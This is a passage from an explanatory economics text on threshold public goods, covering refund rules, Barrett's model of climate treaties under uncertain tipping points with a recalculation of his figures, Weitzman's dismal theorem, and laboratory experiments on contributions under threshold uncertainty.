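Now suppose the neighbours get their money back if the box holds too little. Economists call this a *subscription game*. A neighbour's expected payoff becomes (*v* − *x*) × *H*(*G*), because she pays only if the tree goes. She wants to add another pound while

(*v* − *x*) × *h*(*G*) > *H*(*G*)

Refunds have two opposing effects on the incentive to contribute. An extra pound costs a contributor less on average, because she loses it only if the group succeeds. But she also gains less from success. Without refunds, she loses her contribution *x* either way, so success leaves her £10 better off than failure. With refunds, she gets *x* back if the group fails, so the difference is only £10 − *x*.

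The next table gives the chance that the tree is removed in the equilibrium with the most contributions, when every price in the range is equally likely.

| Possible price | Without refunds | With refunds | Price is below £50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £27 to £33 | 100% | 64% | 100% |
| £24 to £36 | 0% | 36% | 100% |
| £15 to £45 | 0% | 19% | 100% |
| £0 to £60 | 0% | 14% | 83% |

For the wider ranges, refunds lead neighbours to contribute when they would otherwise give nothing. When the price lies between £24 and £36, each neighbour offers about £5.67 and gains £1.56 on average. But for the range from £27 to £33, refunds make everyone worse off. Each neighbour is tempted to offer a little less, since failure no longer costs her anything, and her average gain falls from £3.40 to £2.45. If the range is narrower than about £3.60, the neighbours can still cover the highest price with refunds.

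Refunds protect people from losing their money when contributions fall short of the threshold, but they don't remove the incentive to free-ride, since each person still hopes the others will pay. McBride makes the same point about rebating any contributions above the threshold, which removes the risk of overpaying but not the wish to let others pay. He adds that rebates are less practical when people contribute time and effort.

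### Refunds when nobody knows what the good is worth to others

In the example so far, the neighbours know that everyone values the lane at £10. In Barbieri and Malueg's model, each player knows only her own value and the distribution of everyone else's. The cost is uncertain, and players get their money back if contributions don't cover it.

The strategies are simple when every cost from zero up to some maximum is equally likely, and that maximum is at least the sum of the highest values the players could have. The chance of success is then proportional to the total offered. A player therefore needs to know only *K*, the average total she expects from the others, and not how it might vary. Her payoff is proportional to (*v* − *x*) × (*x* + *K*), which is largest when

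*x* = ½ × (*v* − *K*)

If *v* is below *K*, she offers nothing. Otherwise she offers half of the difference.

Barbieri and Malueg work out a case with two players. Suppose each player's value for the good is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £10, and its cost is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £20. Each player then offers £1.72 on average. A player who values the good at less than £1.72 offers nothing, and one who values it at £10 offers £4.14. The players get the good about 17% of the time, although their combined value exceeds its cost 50% of the time.

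This game has only one equilibrium, whereas a known cost, as in the streetlight example, usually allows a continuum of them. With a known cost, a player has to make up the whole of any cut in the other's offer. With an uncertain cost, if the second player expects £1 less from the first, she raises her own offer by at most 50p, and the first responds to that change by at most 25p. The first player's average offer therefore cannot differ by £1 between two equilibria. It is not an equilibrium for both players to offer nothing, because the cost might be close to zero and a failed offer costs nothing.

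Barbieri and Malueg prove that the equilibrium is unique for any number of players when all costs are equally likely. For two players, their proof requires only that the cost range starts at zero and reaches high enough, and that the probability density never rises as the cost increases. The range from £24 to £36 does not start at zero, and nobody contributing is still an equilibrium there, even with refunds.

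The same two-player game also helps show whether allowing small contributions is useful. If each player must offer either £4.14 or nothing, average contributions and the chance of success are exactly the same as when players can offer any amount. Any other fixed amount does worse. Free choice therefore brings the chance of success no closer to 50% than the best fixed amount does.

### The loss that remains

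The shortfall, which Barbieri and Malueg attribute chiefly to free-riding, is not mainly due to private values. If both players were certain to value the good at £5, each would offer £1.67. The average offer is £1.72 when values are spread evenly between £0 and £10, and £2 when each value is either £0 or £10 with equal probability. Offers cannot go below zero, so a player with a very low value reduces the average less than a player with a very high value raises it. In the version published in 2010, Barbieri and Malueg state the general result that a mean-preserving spread in players' values increases contributions.

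The loss is easiest to see at high costs. In the two-player example, the players never offer more than £8.28 in total, so they never get a good that costs £12, even when each values it at £10.

A planner who did not know the players' values for the good could not simply order the right amount of spending, since players might misreport them. Barbieri and Malueg therefore consider only schemes that give people reason to report their values truthfully and leave nobody worse off than if they stayed out. Even with these restrictions, when all costs are equally likely, some scheme would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off.

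Outside money raises total contributions, but the players give less in response. Barbieri and Malueg show that, in a group of *n* players, an outside contribution of £1 reduces the group's own contributions by less than *n*/(*n* + 1) of a pound, which is about 83p for five players. Adding a member also raises the expected total, although the original members each give less on average, and none of them is worse off.

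## Theory of approaching catastrophes: how an unknown tipping point undoes a treaty

Cutting emissions is like contributing without refunds, because a country that pays for deep cuts gets nothing back if the world as a whole does too little. The public good here is avoiding a climate *tipping point*, a level of warming at which some part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet, shifts abruptly into a different state. In the 2013 version of *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, Barrett asks whether fear of crossing such a point could hold a climate treaty together without a world government to enforce it. Barrett concludes that it could if countries knew where the point was, but that uncertainty about its location normally makes coordination collapse. With suitable changes, the model also fits debris in orbit, antibiotic resistance and overfishing.

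There are *N* identical countries. Each chooses its *abatement*, *q*, the amount by which it cuts emissions below their normal course, and *Q* is the total. Every unit of abatement slows gradual warming, which is worth *b* to each country, whoever does the abating. Abating *q* units costs a country *cq*²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last, and the next unit always costs about *cq*. (In earlier sections *c* was the cost of a whole contribution. Here it sets how steeply costs rise.) If total abatement misses the threshold, every country also loses *X*. A country's payoff is therefore

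*bQ* − *cq*²/2 if the threshold is met, and *bQ* − *cq*²/2 − *X* if it is not.

In Barrett's main example, *b* and *c* both equal one and there are 20 countries, which he suggests thinking of as the G20. If gradual warming were the only problem, each country acting alone would abate one unit, for a total of 20. Acting together, they would abate 20 units each, for a total of 400, because each unit benefits all 20 countries. This is the familiar prisoners' dilemma of climate policy. Avoiding the catastrophe takes a total of 600 units, or 30 each.

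### When everyone knows the threshold

If the countries meet the threshold, each gets 600 in benefits and pays 450 in costs, for a net of 150. If they give up on it and abate only the 400 units that gradual warming justifies, each nets 200 − *X*. Avoiding the catastrophe is therefore worthwhile for the group if *X* is at least 50.

A single country makes a different comparison. If the other 19 abate 30 units each, it can do the same or drop back to one unit. Dropping back saves it 449.5 in costs, but it loses 29 in benefits from its own abatement, and it brings on the catastrophe. It stays if *X* is at least 420.5. For any known threshold *T*, the condition is

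*X* ≥ (*c*/2) × (*T*/*N* − *b*/*c*)²

When *X* is above 420.5, avoiding the catastrophe is an equilibrium in which every country is pivotal. There is also a bad equilibrium in which each country abates one unit, since no country will make up the missing 581 units by itself unless *X* is enormous, so the countries face a coordination game. When *X* is between 50 and 420.5, they face a prisoners' dilemma over avoiding the catastrophe. The two figures differ because abatement also slows gradual warming. If it only averted the catastrophe, both figures would be 450. The benefits of slower warming lower the group's figure to 50, because the group counts them for all 20 countries, but lower each country's figure only to 420.5.

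In Barrett's treaty model, countries first decide whether to join, then the members choose their abatement together, and the non-members choose theirs last. Suppose that *X* is 1,000 and one country walks out. It would abate up to about 45.7 units to avoid the catastrophe. The remaining 19 know this, so they cut their abatement slightly, to about 29.2 units each, and leave the rest to the country that walked out. That country would then abate more than the 30 units it would have abated inside the treaty, so it has no reason to leave. Barrett proves that whenever avoiding the catastrophe is an equilibrium, a treaty that includes every country can sustain it, and that no other treaty will emerge. A smaller group could also meet the threshold, but each additional unit of abatement costs more than the last, so dividing the work evenly among all countries is cheapest.

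A treaty achieves much less when *X* lies between 50 and 420.5. To deter a country from leaving, the others must credibly threaten to let the catastrophe happen if it leaves. With a threshold of 600, this threat is never credible, because any loss large enough to make a country stay is also large enough that the other 19 would avert the catastrophe without it. With a threshold of 4,000, cooperation can succeed, but only when *X* is between 16,361.5 and 16,371.5, a small part of the range from 16,200 to 19,800.5 in which it is needed. Where cooperation fails, a treaty can still keep three members, who abate three units each and raise the world total from 20 to 26.

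### When the size of the loss is uncertain

As with the neighbours' blocked lane, uncertainty about the loss *X* doesn't change countries' incentives if they know the threshold and care only about average payoffs. They treat a loss that is equally likely to be 200 or 1,000 as a loss of 600, which is large enough to make avoidance an equilibrium, although a certain loss of 200 would not be. Countries that dislike risk would be even keener to avoid this gamble, and they can avoid it completely because they know the threshold.

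Barrett's example of a known threshold with unknown consequences is the Millennium Bug, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began. Everyone knew the date but not how much damage to expect. For the polar ice sheets, both the threshold and the impact are uncertain. On the impact, Barrett cites estimates that losing the Greenland ice sheet would raise sea levels by two to seven metres over a period of 300 to more than 1,000 years. On the threshold, he cites evidence that the large ice sheets disappear at a carbon dioxide concentration somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million.

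### When the threshold is uncertain

In a 2012 lecture, Barrett showed the effect of an uncertain threshold with a game for ten players. Each unit of abatement is worth 5p to every player, the last units cost £1 each, and missing the threshold costs every player £15. Suppose each player contributes 15 units, for a total of 150. If the threshold is known to be 150, a player who holds back one unit saves £1 and loses £15.05. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, holding back one unit raises the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. The player still saves £1 but has an expected loss of 20p, with 15p from the extra risk and 5p from the lost abatement. The ten players together have an expected loss of £2, so the group is £1 worse off each time a player saves £1 this way.

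The general model has the same structure. Let *f*(*Q*) be the density of the threshold at *Q*, so that one more unit of abatement lowers the chance of catastrophe by about *f*(*Q*). A country acting alone stops where the cost of its next unit equals its own benefit:

*cq* = *b* + *X* × *f*(*Q*)

Countries acting together stop where that cost equals the benefit to all of them:

*cq* = *Nb* + *NX* × *f*(*Q*)

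These are again the private test and the group's test from the theory of yes-or-no contributions, and they differ by a factor of *N*.

Suppose that, for the same 20 countries with *X* at 1,000, the threshold follows a normal distribution with a mean of 600 and a standard deviation of 50, so that it lies between 500 and 700 about 95% of the time. Once total abatement reaches 600, one more unit lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.8 percentage points. The country that supplies it gains about 8 from the lower risk and 1 from slower warming, but the unit costs 30. The 20 countries together gain about 180 from it. If they cooperated, they would abate about 708 units in total, leaving a 1.5% chance of catastrophe. Acting separately, each abates one unit, as it would if the tipping point did not exist, and catastrophe is virtually certain.

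If the loss were the same but the threshold were known to be 600, a treaty could have held countries to 600 units of abatement. Uncertainty about the threshold leads them to abate 580 units fewer, even though it makes them want to abate 108 more. This is Barrett's central result on uncertainty, and he stresses that countries can act as if they could ignore the risk even when it is very great.

According to Barrett, the threshold still gives countries some incentive to contribute when the loss is large, the countries are few and the distribution is narrow. If the standard deviation in the example is 10 instead of 50, one more unit near the average lowers the risk by as much as four percentage points. A total of about 608 is then an equilibrium, and a treaty can steer countries towards it. That total still leaves a 22% chance of catastrophe, whereas the best total for the group, about 629,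 would leave roughly 0.2%.

### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

The best-known argument for drastic action on uncertain climate catastrophe depends on the extremes of the probability distribution. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, calls a distribution *fat-tailed* if the probability of ever more extreme outcomes shrinks more slowly than exponentially, and *thin-tailed* otherwise. A normal distribution is thin-tailed, but people who must estimate its spread from limited data should use a Student-*t* distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has fat tails. Weitzman put the chance of eventual warming above 10°C at about 5%, and above 20°C at about 1%, but called these figures "wildly uncertain".

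Weitzman then combines the fat tail with risk aversion. The poorer people are, the more an extra unit of consumption is worth to them. In his model, this worth rises without limit as consumption approaches zero, and it rises faster than the probability of such poverty falls. The expected value of an extra unit in the future is therefore infinite, unless the model sets a floor on consumption. Weitzman bases a floor on the value society places on its survival, measured by what it would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. If that value is 100 times a year's consumption per person, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption, and if it is 1,000 times, the floor is about 0.1%. As the value grows without limit, so does the expected benefit of protecting the future, a result Weitzman calls the *dismal theorem*. In practice, the estimated benefit depends heavily on the value placed on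 society's survival, which nobody knows.

Barrett first replies that if the world always gains from spending more on reducing the threat, whatever the cost, then so does each country, even though most of the benefit goes to others. Every country would then do all it could on its own, and nobody would need a treaty. He also rejects the theorem's assumption that there is no limit to how bad an outcome can be for people's welfare. In his model, countries care only about average payoffs, and their loss is fixed at *X*.

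Under those assumptions, the tails hardly matter. In the example with a standard deviation of 50, replacing the normal distribution with a very fat-tailed one (a Student-*t* with the same scale and three degrees of freedom) raises the group's best total from about 708 to about 723, and the total when countries act separately from 20 to about 20.07. When abatement is very low, a fat tail makes one more unit slightly more likely to avert the catastrophe, but the chance is still far too small to influence a country that counts only its own share of the benefit.

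However, Weitzman's argument is about the tail of the damage distribution, meaning how bad the damage could be, while Barrett's is about the tails of the threshold distribution, meaning where the threshold could lie. In Barrett's model, an extreme threshold is harder to meet, but missing it does no more damage than missing any other. He acknowledges that his result on uncertain impacts requires a finite average loss, which some fat-tailed distributions do not have. Barrett has therefore shown that the shape of the threshold's tails does little to help or hinder a treaty if the average loss is finite and countries are neutral towards risk, but he has not shown that fat-tailed damage is harmless.

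Nordhaus (2010) argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the structure of uncertainty and on risk aversion. Weitzman (2011) replied to his critics that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular formulation.

### Barrett's worked case, recalculated

To get exact numbers, Barrett assumes that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between a lowest value, *Q*min, and a highest value, *Q*max. This distribution favours coordination because the risk disappears at *Q*max and countries can aim for that point. With smoother distributions, such as the normal one above, they stop short of eliminating the risk.

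For a threshold between 590 and 610, Barrett's table gives 8,703 as the smallest *X* at which countries can eliminate the risk by coordinating, but this figure does not follow from his payoff function. With a threshold known to be 600, the minimum was about 421. Barrett calls the result disturbing because it implies that even a little uncertainty makes coordination some 20 times harder.

Suppose all 20 countries abate 30.5 units, which adds up to 610 and removes the risk. A country that holds back one unit saves about 30.5 in costs and loses 1 in benefits from slower warming, a net saving of 29.5. It also raises the chance of catastrophe by 1/20, because the range is 20 units wide, and this costs it *X*/20 on average. It has no reason to hold back if *X*/20 is at least 29.5, so *X* must be at least 590. In general, the condition is

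*X* ≥ (*cQ*max/*N* − *b*) × (*Q*max − *Q*min)

A country might also give up on the target and abate only one unit. To rule this out, *X* must satisfy the condition for a known threshold, with *Q*max in place of *T*. For the range from 590 to 610, this means *X* must be at least 435, which is already true if *X* meets the earlier minimum of 590.

The same condition follows from Barrett's formula for what each country chooses when the threshold is uncertain. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, derive the corresponding condition for a model in which the most expensive units of abatement have a constant cost. There too, *X* must be at least the net cost of a unit times the width of the range. Neither version multiplies this by the number of countries, but the printed figures are exactly *N* times what the known-threshold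 condition gives at *Q*max. If they were right, the required loss would approach 8,410 as the range shrank to nothing, then drop suddenly to 420.5 when the uncertainty vanished. The publication record for Barrett's article lists no correction.

The next table compares the printed and recalculated values of *X*. The first pair of columns shows when the group would want to eliminate the risk, and the second pair shows when doing so is an equilibrium.

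| Possible threshold | Best for the group: printed | Best for the group: recalculated | Equilibrium: printed | Equilibrium: recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 for certain | 50 | 50 | 421 | 421 |
| 590 to 610 | 55 | 55 | 8,703 | 590 |
| 550 to 650 | 78 | 78 | 9,923 | 3,150 |
| 500 to 700 | 113 | 150 | 11,560 | 6,800 |
| 450 to 750 | 153 | 262.5 | 13,323 | 10,950 |

The group's figures change only in the last two rows. The printed values there are the losses at which eliminating the risk is better than ignoring it. But at those values, the group would do even better to reduce the risk without eliminating it, by stopping short of the top of the range.

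Barrett's qualitative conclusion about wide uncertainty still holds, but the one about narrow uncertainty does not. When the threshold could lie anywhere from 450 to 750, countries can coordinate on removing the risk only if the loss is at least 26 times as large as with a known threshold, which is about 42 times the loss that would justify removing it. When the range is 590 to 610, the required loss is about 1.4 times the known-threshold figure. That is about 11 times what full cooperation requires, not 158 times as Barrett states, compared with 8.4 times when the threshold is known. If the range is less than about 15 units wide, a loss of about 431 is always enough, because countries are then more tempted to give up abatement entirely than to trim it by a unit, and giving up makes the catastrophe certain, just as it does when the threshold is known.

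Countries might also coordinate on reducing the risk without eliminating it. Barrett's figures for this case need smaller corrections, partly because his condition compares everyone making the extra effort with nobody making it, whereas an equilibrium depends on what one country gains by deviating alone. When rederived on that basis, the smallest losses at which such an equilibrium exists are about 585, 2,718, 4,923 and 6,615 for the four ranges, compared with printed values of 565, 2,364, 4,728 and 6,323. The risk can still remain high when the range is wide. With a threshold between 500 and 700 and a loss of 4,923, the countries reach a total of about 512 and avoid the catastrophe only 6% of the time.

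The correction also changes how much climate science could help by narrowing the range of possible thresholds. In the printed figures, narrowing the range from 550–650 to 590–610 lowers the required loss from 9,923 to 8,703, which would rarely make a difference. In the recalculated figures, the same narrowing lowers the required loss from 3,150 to 590. For any given loss, avoiding the catastrophe stops being an equilibrium once the range is wider than a certain width, the *dividing line*. With an average threshold of 600 and a loss of 1,000, this width is about 33 units, or roughly 583 to 617. Barrett and Dannenberg later tested such a line in the laboratory.

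### Enforcement that does not depend on the threshold

When the threshold is known, a country that free-rides suffers from the catastrophe it triggers, so the treaty only has to specify what each country should do. When the threshold is very uncertain, a small shortfall raises the risk of catastrophe only slightly, and Barrett concludes that something else must enforce the treaty. He argues that negotiators should concentrate on ways of cutting emissions that encourage collective action without depending on a climate threshold. He also jokes that a doomsday machine programmed to set off a catastrophe at a specified concentration of greenhouse gases would solve the problem.

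One option is to restrict trade with countries that stay out of the treaty, as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did. Another is to agree on technical standards for equipment that becomes more useful as more countries adopt it, so that each country wants to adopt what the others have. In both cases the treaty creates a coordination game that would not otherwise exist. Neither approach is easy to apply to all of climate policy. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) warned that trade restrictions strong enough to work may not be credible or legitimate, and recommended breaking the problem into separate but linked agreements, for instance on individual gases. The 2013 article ends less hopefully, with the advice to prepare for the likelihood that the world will one day cross a catastrophic threshold.

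The recalculation weakens this argument only where uncertainty is already narrow. The range Barrett cites for the ice sheets, 350 to 550 parts per million, is wide. But his units of abatement do not correspond to real emissions, so the model cannot show which side of the dividing line the world is on.

### Unequal countries and the passage of time

The countries in Barrett's model are identical and choose only once. He describes it as compressing perhaps a century of decisions into a single period. Real countries differ greatly in size, costs and exposure to damage, and they can postpone action, watch what happens and renegotiate.

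*Climate thresholds and heterogeneous regions* (Emmerling, Kornek and colleagues, 2020) relaxes both assumptions, using a small theoretical model and two computer models calibrated to real regions. Adding time lets a coalition delay crossing the threshold, an option that Barrett's countries lack. Delay may be worthwhile even if staying below the threshold for ever costs too much.

Inequality matters because only some regions are pivotal. In one of the computer models, a coalition of all 11 regions keeps warming below a known threshold of 2.5°C. If any one of Russia, Japan or the group labelled Rest of the World leaves, the others make up the difference and the catastrophe is still avoided. If any of the other eight leaves, the remaining members stop trying to stay below the threshold. This gives six of the eight, including Europe, the United States and India, a reason to stay that they would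 not have without a threshold. China and the Middle East would still rather leave, because their abatement costs exceed even the large benefit of avoiding the catastrophe. Payments between regions can keep everyone in, although there is much less scope for this in the second computer model.

In Barrett's treaty, the members that remain after a country leaves move first and can force it to do more. In the models of Emmerling and colleagues, they cannot, so a region that is not pivotal leaves the extra work to the others. Barrett's finding that every country joins the treaty when the threshold is known and the loss is large enough therefore depends partly on the power he gives to the remaining members.

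Models that follow countries over time give mixed results. In Schmidt's (2017) *Dynamic cooperation with tipping points in the climate system*, countries can spread their abatement efficiently over the years, and cooperation often improves the outcome substantially. In some cases, the stable coalition is just large enough for its members to invest in avoiding the catastrophe. In the model of Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), which has unequal regions and an uncertain tipping event, coalitions expand briefly after the climate tips, then shrink again. Sharing technology brings greater collective benefits in that model than imposing sanctions, whereas Barrett stresses enforcement.

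None of this restores a threshold's power to coordinate when its location is unknown. When Emmerling and colleagues made the location uncertain, the scope for cooperation among unequal regions shrank significantly, as it had among identical ones.

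## Laboratory experiments on threshold goods

Researchers test these theories by dividing students into small groups and giving each student some money or tokens to keep or contribute. Everyone in a group earns a bonus if the group's contributions reach the threshold. Some groups know the threshold, while others know only the range from which a computer will draw it. The researchers pay the students according to the results, so contributing costs them real money.

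### Early experiments

The first experiments mostly found that uncertainty lowered contributions. Wit and Wilke (1998), in *Public good provision under environmental and social uncertainty*, separately varied how unsure people were about the threshold and about each other. Au (2004) studied the same kind of good in *Criticality and environmental uncertainty in step-level public goods dilemmas*. According to McBride, people in both experiments contributed one after another in groups of five, every threshold in the range was equally likely, and people gave less when the range was wider.

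McBride also cites a 1998 experiment by Gustafsson, Biel and Gärling as a similar finding with simultaneous choices. Their 1999 experiments are about taking rather than giving. In one, reported in *Overharvesting of resources of unknown size*, they asked students how much they wanted from a shared pool of money. A large pool benefits people who take from it, just as a low threshold benefits people who contribute. As the pool's size became more uncertain, students' requests rose by more than their guesses about its size, even when nobody else's request affected what they received. Gustafsson and colleagues concluded that the students were biased towards the outcome they wanted, not racing to take money before others did.

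A second paper, *Outcome-desirability bias in resource management problems* (1999), suggests how this might happen. Gustafsson and colleagues showed 48 students a series of past pool sizes, drawn from a narrow or a wide range. After seeing the numbers one at a time, students asked for more from the pool when the range was wide, although the width did not affect estimates of the pool's size. Gustafsson and colleagues attribute this to selective memory for the numbers people liked. A contributor with the same bias would expect a low threshold and might decide her contribution was unnecessary.

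However, people may request more without being optimistic about the pool's size. Under the usual rule in such games, anyone whose request exceeds the pool gets nothing. If the pool is equally likely to hold any amount from £250 to £750, a person with no rivals gets the most on average by asking for £375. If the range widens to between nothing and £1,000, her best request rises to £500, although her best guess about the pool's size has not changed.

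In *Provision of step-level public goods with uncertain provision threshold and continuous contribution*, Suleiman, Budescu and Rapoport (2001) let people choose how much to give, and varied both the width of the threshold range and its average. Widening the range raised contributions when the average was low and reduced them when it was high, though the reduction was not statistically significant. In both cases, a wider range led people to expect larger contributions from the others.

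They compared these results with a model in which each person maximises her own expected payoff and another in which the group cooperates. The cooperative model fitted better, which they took as a sign that people use rules of fairness to coordinate without talking. The neighbours who hire a contractor would show the same pattern if they split the highest possible price equally. The lower the average price, the more each share can rise before it exceeds the £10 that the lane is worth to each of them.

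### McBride's experiment

McBride's theory implies that the effect of uncertainty depends on the value of the good, which the earlier experiments had not varied. He therefore varied both the value and the threshold range, in 14 sessions with 25 or 30 students each at the University of California, Los Angeles.

After four practice rounds, the students played 30 rounds for money (26 in one session). In each round, a computer sorted them into new, anonymous groups of five and gave each student one token, which she could keep or spend. If enough members of a group spent their tokens, all five received the value of the good, which was three tokens in one session and six in the others. Contributing therefore cost either a third or a sixth of the good's value.

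The table compares the predictions with the average number of contributors from the eighth round on, after the students had had some chance to learn. The third column gives the largest number of contributors in equilibrium, and the fourth gives the average if all five students contribute with the same probability.

| Value of the good | Threshold | Predicted | Predicted if all randomize | Observed |
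|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens | 3 | 3 | 3.1 | 2.67 |
| 3 tokens | 1 to 5 | 0 | 0 | 2.30 |
| 6 tokens | 3 | 3 | 3.9 | 3.43 |
| 6 tokens | 2 to 4 | 4 | 4.2 | 3.45 |
| 6 tokens | 1 to 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.56 |

Average contributions moved in the predicted directions, but much less than predicted. When the good was worth three tokens, the widest range of possible thresholds was predicted to end contributions, but nearly half the students still contributed. When it was worth six, contributions barely rose.

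Even these small changes are uncertain. The fall at three tokens comes from a single session of 25 students. The rise from 3.43 to 3.56 is not quite statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and McBride's test treats every decision as independent, although each student made up to 30 of them.

In seven sessions, McBride changed the range halfway through, so that the same students faced two different ranges. He considers these sessions a better test because some groups of students may simply be more generous than others. With the six-token good, two sessions compared a known threshold with a range of two to four, and in both, groups averaged about 0.25 more contributors under the range. Four sessions compared a known threshold with a range of one to five. Contributions were higher under the wide range in one session and lower in the other three. The rise in the last row of the table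 therefore comes from sessions in which the range never changed, including one with an unusually high average of 3.96. The evidence that uncertainty can raise contributions is stronger for a small increase in uncertainty than for a large one.

Students could make their group better off by contributing when the *c*/*v* rule implied that they shouldn't. In one case, the good was worth three tokens to each of the five members, and the threshold could be anything from one to five. If everyone had followed the rule, no group would have received the good. Instead, an average of 2.3 students per group contributed, which gave the group a 46% chance of success. That chance was worth 6.9 tokens to the group as a whole, and the contributions cost 2.3.

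### Pivotality matters, but not as the rule says

Before each choice, McBride asked every student to estimate the chance that exactly zero, one, two, three or four of the others would spend their tokens. He paid more for accurate forecasts, up to half the value of the good. He used the answers to calculate how likely each student thought she was to be pivotal. He did not ask this directly because the question might have suggested that students should base their choices on it.

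Suppose a student thinks the chances that zero, one, two, three or four others will contribute are 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%, respectively. If the threshold is three, she is pivotal when exactly two others contribute, a chance of 40%. If the threshold is equally likely to be two, three or four, her chance of being pivotal is a third of the combined probability that one, two or three others contribute, or about 27%. If it is equally likely to be any number from one to five, her chance is 20% whatever she expects the others to do. Contributing is worthwhile in all three cases if the good is worth six tokens, which requires a chance above 17%, but only in the first case if it is worth three, which requires a chance above 33%.

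The forecasts seem to reflect what students had learned. In 75% of cases, a student's average forecast moved towards what had happened in the previous round. If one more person had contributed than she expected, her next forecast rose by about 0.13 of a person.

Given these forecasts, 65% of decisions agreed with the *c*/*v* rule. Guessing that every student would always contribute would have been right slightly more often, about 67% of the time. Students contributed about 70% of the time when the rule favoured contributing and roughly 60% of the time when it did not.

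The widest range gives the clearest test of the rule, because the students' forecasts don't matter there. If the good is worth three tokens, spending a token returns 0.6 tokens on average, so a student who followed the rule would never contribute. If it is worth six, the average return is 1.2 tokens, so the student would always contribute. Over all rounds, the students contributed 50% of the time when the good was worth three tokens and 70% of the time when it was worth six.

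Students were nevertheless more likely to contribute when their forecasts implied a higher chance of being pivotal. The proportion who contributed rose gradually, from just under half of those whose chance was furthest below *c*/*v* to about three quarters of those furthest above it, with no jump at *c*/*v* itself. This pattern does not prove that the forecasts caused the choices, because each student made the two moments apart, and someone who had already decided to contribute might have adjusted her forecast to match.

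This gradual response may explain why the widest range often failed to raise contributions. The student in the example has a 40% chance of being pivotal when the threshold is known to be three, and a 20% chance when it could be anything from one to five. Both chances are high enough to justify contributing to a six-token good, so under the rule she contributes in either case. But if her willingness to contribute rises gradually with her chance of being pivotal, she will contribute less often when the range is wide.

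McBride suggests that some students misunderstood the game, disliked or enjoyed risk, or cared about the others. The students worried less about contributing to an effort that would have succeeded anyway than about contributing to one that would fail, which is consistent with risk aversion but also with wanting the group to succeed. In preliminary work, he predicted about 90% of decisions correctly by estimating the students' risk aversion and their general tendency to cooperate. Adding parameters usually improves a model's fit to the same data, so this is weaker evidence than a successful prediction about new students would be.

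### A peak at moderate uncertainty

With a suitable cost, the theory predicts that contributions rise as the range of possible thresholds widens and then collapse. *Cooperative choice and its framing effect under threshold uncertainty* (Kotani, Tanaka and Managi, 2011) tested this prediction with 320 students at Yokohama National University. The students played ten rounds in groups of five, with new partners each round. Contributing cost 60 cents and success was worth 185 cents to each group member, so *c*/*v* was about 32%.

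Half the students played a game about providing a good, in which they chose whether to give up 60 cents. The other half played a game about preventing a harm, in which they chose whether to take 60 cents, and the group lost its bonus if too many did. The money at stake was the same in both games. The table shows how often students cooperated, by giving in the first game or not taking in the second.

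| Cooperators needed | Most in equilibrium | Providing a good | Preventing a harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| 2 or 3 | 3 | 41.7% | 41.0% |
| 2 to 4 | 4 | 46.5% | 43.2% |
| 1 to 5 | 0 | 34.2% | 27.5% |

Cooperation peaked at the same range in both games and fell at the widest range. The wording made no significant difference overall. An earlier test had classed some students as individualistic and others as cooperative. The individualistic students generally cooperated more when providing a good, while the cooperative students generally cooperated more when preventing a harm. These two tendencies largely cancelled out.

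Cooperation follows the shape the theory predicts, but a rate of 46.5% means about 2.3 cooperators per group, not four. The equilibrium with four is also fragile, since each cooperator gains less than two cents on average by cooperating. It requires the group to agree on who will cooperate, which is hard for strangers who change partners every round. If they all cooperate with the same probability, a student's chance of being pivotal in the range of two to four never exceeds about 29%, below the 32% she needs. The theory then predicts no cooperation in the range where the students cooperated most. A gradual response like the one McBride found does not explain the peak by itself either.

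Each combination of row and wording also comes from a single session of 40 students, so differences between sessions could explain some of the pattern. Islam, Tanaka and Kotani (*Sharing information and threshold ambiguity in public bads prevention*, 2024) later ran the harm-prevention game with a known threshold and equivalent payoffs at Kochi University of Technology. The cooperation rate was 42.0%, compared with 35.5% in Yokohama, a gap almost as large as the rise to the peak in either game.

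Kotani and colleagues conclude that research to narrow down an environmental threshold deserves some effort, but that pinpointing it may not be worth the cost. An experiment like theirs can show whether people contribute more or less when the range of possible thresholds widens, and can help identify why, but a government cannot use it to determine how much uncertainty is best. The subjects were students who earned about $20 each, all had the same choices, and knew exactly which thresholds were possible. States and firms differ in size and in what they stand to lose, and the people who decide for them are usually not the only ones who pay.

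### Why the results differ

The cost of contributing accounts for some of the disagreement. When *c*/*v* was about one in three, McBride found fewer contributions when the threshold could be anywhere from one to five than when it was known, as did Kotani and colleagues. When *c*/*v* was one in six, McBride found little change. This is roughly what the theory predicts, although no experiment produced a fall close to the predicted collapse. The early experiments held the value of the good fixed, so they do not show that uncertainty would lower contributions to a more valuable good.

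The order of play may matter too. Anwar and Georgalos (2024) report in *Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game* that most earlier experiments found taking turns more effective than choosing simultaneously. Some of these experiments used threshold games, including one by Erev and Rapoport (1990) with 195 students in groups of five. Seeing who has already contributed helps less when the threshold is uncertain, as with the neighbours who decided in turn. This may be why contributions fell in the sequential experiments of Wit and Wilke and of Au.

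When people can choose how much to give, they can respond to a higher possible threshold by giving a little more. This may have helped contributions rise in the low-average groups of Suleiman, Budescu and Rapoport. In McBride's game, each person had only one token, so contributions could rise only if people who had been keeping theirs started to contribute.

Optimism about the threshold would lower contributions whatever the good was worth, so it could add to the fall at high costs and offset some of the rise at low costs. But it cannot explain why contributions rose in both of McBride's sessions that compared a known threshold with a range of two to four.

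Some experiments find no effect. In *The role of risk aversion in public goods dilemmas with environmental uncertainty* (2019), students did not respond to changes in uncertainty, although their attitudes to risk were significantly related to how much they gave. Differences in procedure may also affect how much people contribute. With a known threshold of three and a *c*/*v* of about one in three, students contributed a little over half the time in Los Angeles and about 40% of the time in Yokohama. McBride had asked his students to forecast each other's behaviour in every round, and he warns that this may change what people do.

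### Communication and social learning

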